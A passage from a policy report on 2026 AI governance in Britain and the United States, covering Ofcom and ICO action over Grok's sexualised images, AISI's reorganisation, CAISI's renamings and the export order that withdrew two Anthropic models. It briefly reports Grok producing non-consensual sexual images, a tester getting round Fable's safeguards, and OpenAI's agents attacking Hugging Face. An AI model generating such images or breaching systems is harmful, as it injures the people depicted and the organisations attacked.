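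On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. An image that Grok posts on X is in scope because other users can see it. If the separate Grok app makes the same image in a private conversation, without searching the internet, the main duties on illegal content do not apply. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate whether the standalone app had created illegal images, only whether xAI had broken the age-check rules for pornography.

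The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day and could go further. It is examining, among other things, whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Three days later, creating or requesting such an image also became an offence; the law had previously covered sharing them. On 16 February, City AM reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, planned to bring chatbots within the Online Safety Act.

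On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X changed its systems at once, and Ofcom set aside that part of the investigation without a finding. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

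According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, if it finds a breach. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. After nine months, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding.

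### What existing law does well

The Grok case is good evidence for relying on existing laws. Ofcom opened a formal investigation seven days after first contacting X, and the ICO began its own without an AI statute. A government that had waited for a dedicated AI law would have had nothing to enforce in January. X also changed its product twice without being fined, first on Grok's images and then on age checks. The timing suggests that pressure from Ofcom helped, although X also faced public anger and inquiries in other countries.

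Knowing the sector probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker. Ofcom already dealt with X over hate and terrorist content. In May 2026 it accepted X's commitments to review reports of such content faster, and by October X had met its targets. A new AI agency would have had to build that relationship from scratch.

The available penalties are large, and Meta's settlement suggests that American states can collect very large sums. Ofcom's record so far is much weaker. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, attributes much of this to an early focus on small services, most of them overseas. Some had deliberately structured their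 companies to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects large firms to pay more often, since they usually have assets in the UK. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Ofcom fined X, but they suggest that fines have little effect on the small, anonymous sites that run many nudification services.

### Gaps, expertise and delay

In both the Undress.cc and Grok cases, the most obvious wrong was making sexual images of people without their consent, and Ofcom's duties covered only part of it. Coordination between regulators cannot fix this kind of gap if none of them has the power to act. In Grok's case, the ICO could cover some of what Ofcom could not, but only because the images involved personal data.

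American companies face a different difficulty, because state and federal authorities may make conflicting demands. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warned that this might deceive consumers and lead to federal enforcement.

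Technical expertise is harder to measure. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee judged the £10 million the government had announced for regulators' AI capabilities "clearly insufficient". The committee made that judgement before the current generation of models and the Grok investigation. Ofcom's audit of Grok shows that a regulator can run useful tests of its own. Ofcom did not need a copy of the model without safeguards, because the legal question was what X's users could see and do.

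A case about autonomous agents would require far more expertise, and most of the British government's specialists in that field work at AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which regulators could also adopt. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and this concern is one reason people disagree about whether a safety institute should take on present harms.

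Regulators can also act before harm occurs. The Online Safety Act makes platforms assess the risk of illegal content in advance, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. But when a platform fails in these duties, the remedy is slow. Ofcom can seek a full court order against a site only while the breach continues, so a site can block British users, escape the order and reopen later. Even for an interim order, Ofcom has to show that a breach is likely, which in practice takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply for orders before a site returns, and lowering the standard of proof in urgent cases. Ofcom would still have to go through the courts, so Griffiths also raises the possibility of a new power that would let Ofcom itself order a company to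 act during an investigation.

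## The United Kingdom: a narrow evaluator at the centre of government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to study risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government told AISI not to focus on bias, which is now mainly a matter for Britain's equality and data-protection regulators. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished the department that housed AISI and moved the institute into the prime minister's office, alongside the officials who are trying to get the public sector to use more AI.

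### The new name and remit

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

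Kyle also gave the institute a criminal-misuse team, which does research jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. That harm is already happening, so the new remit covered present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Kyle limited the remit to national security and crime. It therefore included fraud but not hiring tools that reject women, since discrimination at work is usually a matter for an employment tribunal rather than the police.

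Loss of control stayed in AISI's remit, although it could happen without anyone committing a crime. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI still covered the subject a year later. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department and now the minister for AI, cited the institute's research when he answered a parliamentary question about preparations for a loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

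Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. In a written statement to Parliament, also on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start. They were probably right about how the staff spent most of their time, but the government had named bias as part of the job in 2023, so the official remit shrank. If AISI's researchers wanted to test frontier models for discrimination on a large scale, they would first have to persuade a minister to reverse a public decision.

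Misinformation is a less clear case. Kyle did not list it among the dropped subjects, and the AI Security Institute has continued to study a closely related subject, how conversational AI persuades people. In October 2026 its website still featured its large-scale experiments on persuasion, which the journal *Science* had published.

Kyle widened the institute's task in one respect by telling it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. AISI's joint study of Kimi K3 with the American evaluator is an example of that work.

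### Where the dropped subjects went

Kyle's letter told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech in other ways, and it named two programmes.

One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for projects to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems. The government had opened it in October 2023 with up to £400,000 and had chosen the winners in 2024, before Kyle's letter. A competition of this size can pay for a few useful tools in fields such as recruitment or health care, but not for a permanent staff to test each new frontier model for bias, as AISI's staff do for hacking.

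The other programme, which continued, was the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system does what its maker claims and meets the relevant standards. In September 2025 the department published a plan for this work. Its aim was to create a "world-leading AI assurance market", according to the ministerial statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). Ministers hoped that such a market would increase trust, drive growth and attract businesses that want to adopt AI. The programme is closer to promotion than to policing present harms because, although an assurance firm may well find that a client's software discriminates, the client normally decides whether to hire the firm and what to ask it.

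Neither programme filled the gap AISI left, and the department responsible for both ceased to exist ten months after the assurance plan. When the government set out who would take over the department's work, it assigned online safety and disinformation to the culture department but did not mention AI assurance or bias in AI systems. It also moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity, which handles equality policy, from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. A minister who wanted to address discriminatory algorithms would now have to work with at least three departments.

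Some of the ideas behind assurance have reappeared in the government's work on catastrophic risk. In October 2026 the government promised to support "AI verification", which means checking claims about how a company developed, tested and assessed its systems. It presented verification as a way to reduce serious AI risks and did not mention fairness.

### The break-up of the technology department

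Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. By 2026 it handled nearly all of the national government's AI work. It promoted the industry, wrote the policy behind online safety and data-protection law, ran the government's digital service and housed AISI. Its secretary of state was therefore responsible for AI promotion, present-harm policy and catastrophic-risk evaluation, though independent regulators enforced the law on present harms.

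Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department in his first week. As Ball (2026) noted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Starmer had talked repeatedly about growth through AI, whereas Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* cited people familiar with the discussions, who said the idea came from officials in the Cabinet Office, one of the departments that gained from it, and was then approved by Burnham's team.

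The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, divided the department's work among three others. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet within the Cabinet Office, and AISI is now part of that new office. Online safety, disinformation, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

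Two days later the government announced the AI Taskforce, a unit in the new office that directs the national AI strategy and leads on AI adoption across the public sector. Narayan, whom Burnham promoted to attend Cabinet, leads the Taskforce as minister. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and works alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State.

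Dividing the rest of the department's work took longer. Ministers made a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, and the next day the three secretaries of state who had inherited the work set out the allocation in a letter to Onwurah's committee. The business department received AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the culture department received cyber-security policy and oversight of the technology sector. The prime minister's office and the Treasury would share the AI Economics Institute. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that a "small number of policy areas" were still unassigned and that some staff did not know where they would work.

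| Work | Home after the reorganisation | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy; AI adoption in the public sector | AI Taskforce and Cabinet Office | Promotion |
| AISI | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Catastrophic-risk evaluation, with some research on crime |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; the Sovereign AI Fund | Business department | Promotion |
| Online safety, disinformation and oversight of the data-protection regulator | Culture department | Present harms |
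| Cyber-security policy | Culture department | Protection against attacks of every size |
| Equality policy | Housing ministry | Present harms |

AISI's own website was slow to catch up. At the end of November it still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

### What the new arrangement combines and separates

AISI and the Taskforce are separate units in the same office, and Narayan is the minister for both. If AISI found a serious weakness in a model that government departments were about to give their staff, Narayan would hear about it early and could delay the roll-out, which is an advantage of this arrangement. But he is also responsible for making the roll-out succeed, so he would have a political reason to hope the weakness was minor. AISI's staff are civil servants who work for him, and no statute protects their right to publish. This is a flaw in the design,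 but there is no record so far of suppressed results.

The combination predates Burnham's government. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services and scientific research. The technology department's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it. Anthropic's chief executive welcomed the deal and, in the same statement, promised to keep working with AISI to evaluate its models. Anthropic was thus a commercial partner of one part of the department while voluntarily submitting its models to another for testing.

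The reorganisation partly separated those two relationships. The Sovereign AI Fund is now in the business department and AISI is not. But Narayan is a minister in both the business department and the Cabinet Office, so he also has a part in promoting AI to private industry.

Staff also hold posts on both sides. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung then gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. In a tribute, Narayan credited Leung with both building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Such expertise is scarce, so it makes sense to use one specialist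 in both roles. It may also be good for safety, since the Taskforce now gets advice from someone who has seen AISI's results. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an adviser is speaking for the evaluator or for the strategy.

Responsibility for present harms moved furthest from the centre. Before July 2026 the minister responsible for AISI also oversaw the policy behind Ofcom's work on online safety. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, now oversees that policy, and Koopman reports that she is also taking over responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office. AISI's work and the regulation of present harms should therefore no longer compete for one minister's attention. But some problems involve more than one department. If a new model makes it easy to produce sexual images of children, AISI's criminal-misuse team can study the model and the Home Office can propose changes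 to criminal law, but Nandy is responsible for the law on what platforms must do about the images.

Narayan has treated these harms as part of the job too. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) claimed credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images without consent and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Narayan also described working "hand in glove" with Nandy on new harms. This kind of cooperation may not continue under their successors, because it depends on the two ministers getting on.

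### The government's reasons and the critics

The government put online safety with media and telecoms because the boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had broken down. It put science and innovation with business to connect research to firms that could use it. More generally, it argued that technology is the foundation of all future industry and public services and should not be treated as a separate sector.

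For AI the main argument was speed. Officials said the Cabinet Office would lead on adoption because transforming the civil service was urgent, and they listed AISI's move among the steps needed "to deliver this step change". The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* offered the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as a model of what an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister could achieve. The comparison is only partly helpful. The Vaccines Taskforce had one main task, getting vaccines quickly, and an independent medicines regulator decided whether they were safe enough to use. The AI Taskforce has a much broader task, several lines of accountability and no equivalent regulator for frontier models.

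Neither of the July announcements gave a safety reason for moving AISI. Narayan said in July that AI was at the Cabinet table so that Britain could reindustrialise, secure the country and support public services. In the October speech, the reason given for the Cabinet seat was that the government's first responsibility is to keep the country safe. The public had learned much more in between about AI agents breaking into real organisations, so the change in emphasis may reflect events more than any plan behind the reorganisation.

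Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, considered the whole change a mistake. Her main complaint in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* is that the technology department had just recovered from the disruption of being set up. A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. The old department could also consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. Now the AI minister has responsibilities in two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator. The incubator's staff build AI tools for public services, so the Taskforce leads on adoption while an important group of builders works for Nandy.

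Dunlop also doubted that a central position would speed up adoption. The Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Dunlop argued that if the technology department lacked influence, the prime minister could simply have given it more support.

These objections are mostly about competence. Dunlop did not argue that different bodies should handle adoption and safety testing, and the old department, which she defends, had combined them. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* reports that Onwurah similarly warned that the change could fragment policy and overload departments without the capacity to deal with it.

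Business opinion was more mixed. The Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* welcomed Narayan's promotion but pointed out that he no longer had a dedicated department's budget and staff to carry out decisions. Carter, a commentator interviewed by SC Media UK, expected the move to give AISI more direct influence over decisions across government, and thought industry would benefit if clearer security guidance followed. But Carter warned that changes on this scale had delayed legislation before.

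Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, told the chamber that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. He asked whether AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit would keep their momentum.

For AISI, the answer so far seems to be yes. It kept testing new models during the autumn, and the serious interruptions had other causes: its own security incident in July, Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, and the White House's request to the American companies. The unallocated policy areas and the staff left waiting are better evidence for the critics, although they concern the rest of the old department. It is too early to judge whether adoption has sped up.

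### From September to the new Cabinet committee

Parliament soon turned from the reorganisation to AI safety. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask what the government had learned from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and the agency.

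The Science and Technology Committee then held hearings on the reorganisation. Its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six witnesses on 15 September, including the heads of the Institute for Government and the Startup Coalition, and the president of the Royal Society.

Narayan was in no hurry to legislate. He wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, saying only that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour Party conference he argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026)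 thought he was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Breese described legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms such as a false intelligence report that could have led to armed conflict.

On 12 October the government announced measures against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. The government decided to extend the pilots, which had already helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. They are the best practical argument yet for keeping adoption and evaluation close together, because the same project spreads the use of AI and reduces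 a risk that AISI studies. The project also makes the government more dependent on companies whose models it tests.

Other measures were at an earlier stage. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident caused by AI agents, since such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, and look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the Cyber Security Centre have most of the technical knowledge needed for such rules, while the culture department is responsible for cyber policy. The four bodies involved, including the Cabinet Office, issued the announcement jointly. If they produce a workable amendment, critics will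 appear to have exaggerated the risk of fragmentation.

Narayan's advice to developers that cannot adequately control the risks was blunt: "do not release the system". AISI has no power to enforce it.

The institute's closeness to the prime minister was most visible at the end of November. On the 29th its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and they published the advice the next day at his request, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the research behind Burnham's warning included AISI's February estimate of how quickly AI's hacking ability was growing, and a newer finding that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

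Burnham used the material immediately. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was moving towards systems that could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend about what they were seeing in their own research. A small testing unit inside an ordinary department would rarely have got such a quick response. But a serious cyber-attack that had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions also contributed, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. According to Woollacott, the National Cyber Security Centre had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The episode does not show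 that AISI can speak independently, because the prime minister chose to publish its letter and another prime minister could keep the next one private.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under his proposals, people could tell when AI was going wrong and intervene, developers would report risks and incidents promptly, and independent experts could check how developers were managing the risks. He also wants the public to be confident that AI is a force for good in science and medicine. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The institute's subject matter is narrower than in 2023, but it now has diplomatic and emergency-planning work as well as testing.

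That autumn's Budget funded a similar mixture. It provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government's announcement did not give AISI's share.

Burnham chairs a new Cabinet committee on AI, whose task is to unlock the technology's opportunities "while managing it safely". It again combines promotion and safety, this time among ministers. The committee could help with the problem Dunlop identified, because Burnham can settle disputes between the business, culture and Cabinet Office ministers that Narayan has no authority to settle alone. It also means that if AISI's warnings ever conflict with the government's growth plans, the prime minister, who is responsible for both, will decide between them.

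## The United States: an evaluator inside the Commerce Department

The American evaluator is a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started out much further from the head of government than AISI is now. In 2026 the Trump administration removed one of the centre's directors, stopped it from publishing reports on models and asked some of its officials to report informally to the White House. That year, politicians and presidential advisers decided which frontier models the public could use.

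### Why a measurement agency got the job

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists maintain units of measurement, compare test methods and write technical guidance that companies can choose to adopt. The agency has almost no power to compel anyone. After a large building collapses, for example, NIST can investigate the cause and recommend changes to building codes, but states and cities decide whether to adopt them.

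In his order on AI of 30 October 2023 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden told NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, particularly for cyber and biological dangers. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. NIST was a legally convenient choice because a president can give an existing agency new work but needs Congress to create a regulator that can fine companies. It also suited the task, because nobody had reliable methods for measuring a model's dangerous skills and NIST specialises in developing methods of measurement. Companies were probably also more willing to show unreleased products to scientists who could not punish them.

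*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. NIST can measure AI systems but cannot set national safety standards for them.

The Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which Transformer notes could conflict with the centre's concern for safety. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also forbid exports that threaten national security. Commerce therefore had one branch that could test a frontier model and another that might be able to restrict it. In June 2026 it imposed restrictions, apparently with little help from the testers.

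### Three names

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had chosen that name and that a draft press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Within days the administration had dropped "safety" from the name, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay within the agency.

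At an awards ceremony in late May, Lutnick had said he wanted companies to have somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI became industry's main contact in government, with orders to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. It was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy.

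CAISI also had to assess foreign models, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found the DeepSeek models weaker, more expensive to use for similar results and much easier to hijack. Lutnick said the report showed that American AI dominates. The security findings were useful to anyone choosing a model, and other researchers could check them because CAISI described its methods. But a commerce secretary can easily publish a report that helps American companies sell their products, so a report that an American model was unsafe would better test CAISI's independence.

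The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. NIST last updated its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The change did not need a vote in Congress because no statute had fixed the old name.

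The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and so would include a spam filter. Unlike the 2025 change, which gave the centre new priorities, this one seems to have changed only the centre's vocabulary. NIST still describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact, but now uses "SI" instead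 of "AI".

### The June order

In April 2026, before the last renaming, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. Banks or utilities, for example, could then use a model to strengthen their defences before attackers had it. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing,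 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order gave most of the work to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, had 60 days to design the framework. They also had to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order mentions NIST only once, in a list of officials to consult, and does not mention CAISI. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered, although CAISI also tests for biological dangers.

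The administration still presented this as a policy of promoting AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order alongside earlier steps to remove regulations that might slow the industry. A voluntary arrangement fit that policy, but it lasted only ten days before the government used compulsion.

### How the government withdrew two models

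In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

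The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to the foreigner's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence, without the usual public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

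Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but saw a large gap in it. The rules fit a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to a model running on the company's servers, and it is far from clear that this remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted that existing law covered it. The department could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber-attack, are controlled technology, but it would then have to explain why it needed to stop all foreign use, including harmless questions.

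The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

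CAISI was well placed to help settle much of this. Its staff could have repeated the method on Fable 5, tried the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and reported how much an attacker would gain. They had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before the letter.

### Who decided

Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department issued the letter, seems to have mattered less. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the White House's first response. But Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the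 letter.

The government intervened more mildly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the initial release at the government's request, and the government later approved a wider one. CAISI was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. In October, an analysis in *Lawfare* called the whole arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the June order had ruled out a formal one.

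The evidence that CAISI had little influence is fairly good but indirect, coming mainly from reporting on who attended meetings and who pressed whom. CAISI did not publish its results for the Anthropic models, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a clear finding, received an ambiguous one or did not ask. Transformer also reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. Still, after the most drastic action any government had taken against a frontier model, the public had two contradictory accounts of the danger and no report from the federal body that tests for it.

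Politics may have influenced the export order. Earlier in the year the administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking capabilities. None of this proves that the security concern was false, but a published test would have made it easier to tell whether the order was based on that concern or on a grudge.

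### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that some of the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

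The story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is now too broad. On 24 November the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gets from using a model. It is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. But the centre has largely stopped publicly judging named products, the part of its work most likely to embarrass a company or contradict the White House. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped.

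A White House official explained the staff move to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, Reuters reported. The events of June support this explanation, since Fall was far removed from the people who made the decisions and his centre's tests apparently made little difference. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

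Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But the administration stopped the centre's model reports months before it moved any staff, so Congress and the public would be less likely to notice if someone did. AISI has also moved closer to its head of government, but it still publishes results on named models, including some from American companies.

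The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a new body led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and to a report on AI's risks that Trump had commissioned from his scientific advisers. The force is meant to carry out an accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not said how it will monitor this. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring if it had enough staff.

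### Two bills in Congress

Because the executive branch created the centre without Congress, it can also rename, move or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's two models were still offline. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had appropriated for 2026. It would also give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

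Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that a procedural rule limited what the committee could authorise to $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

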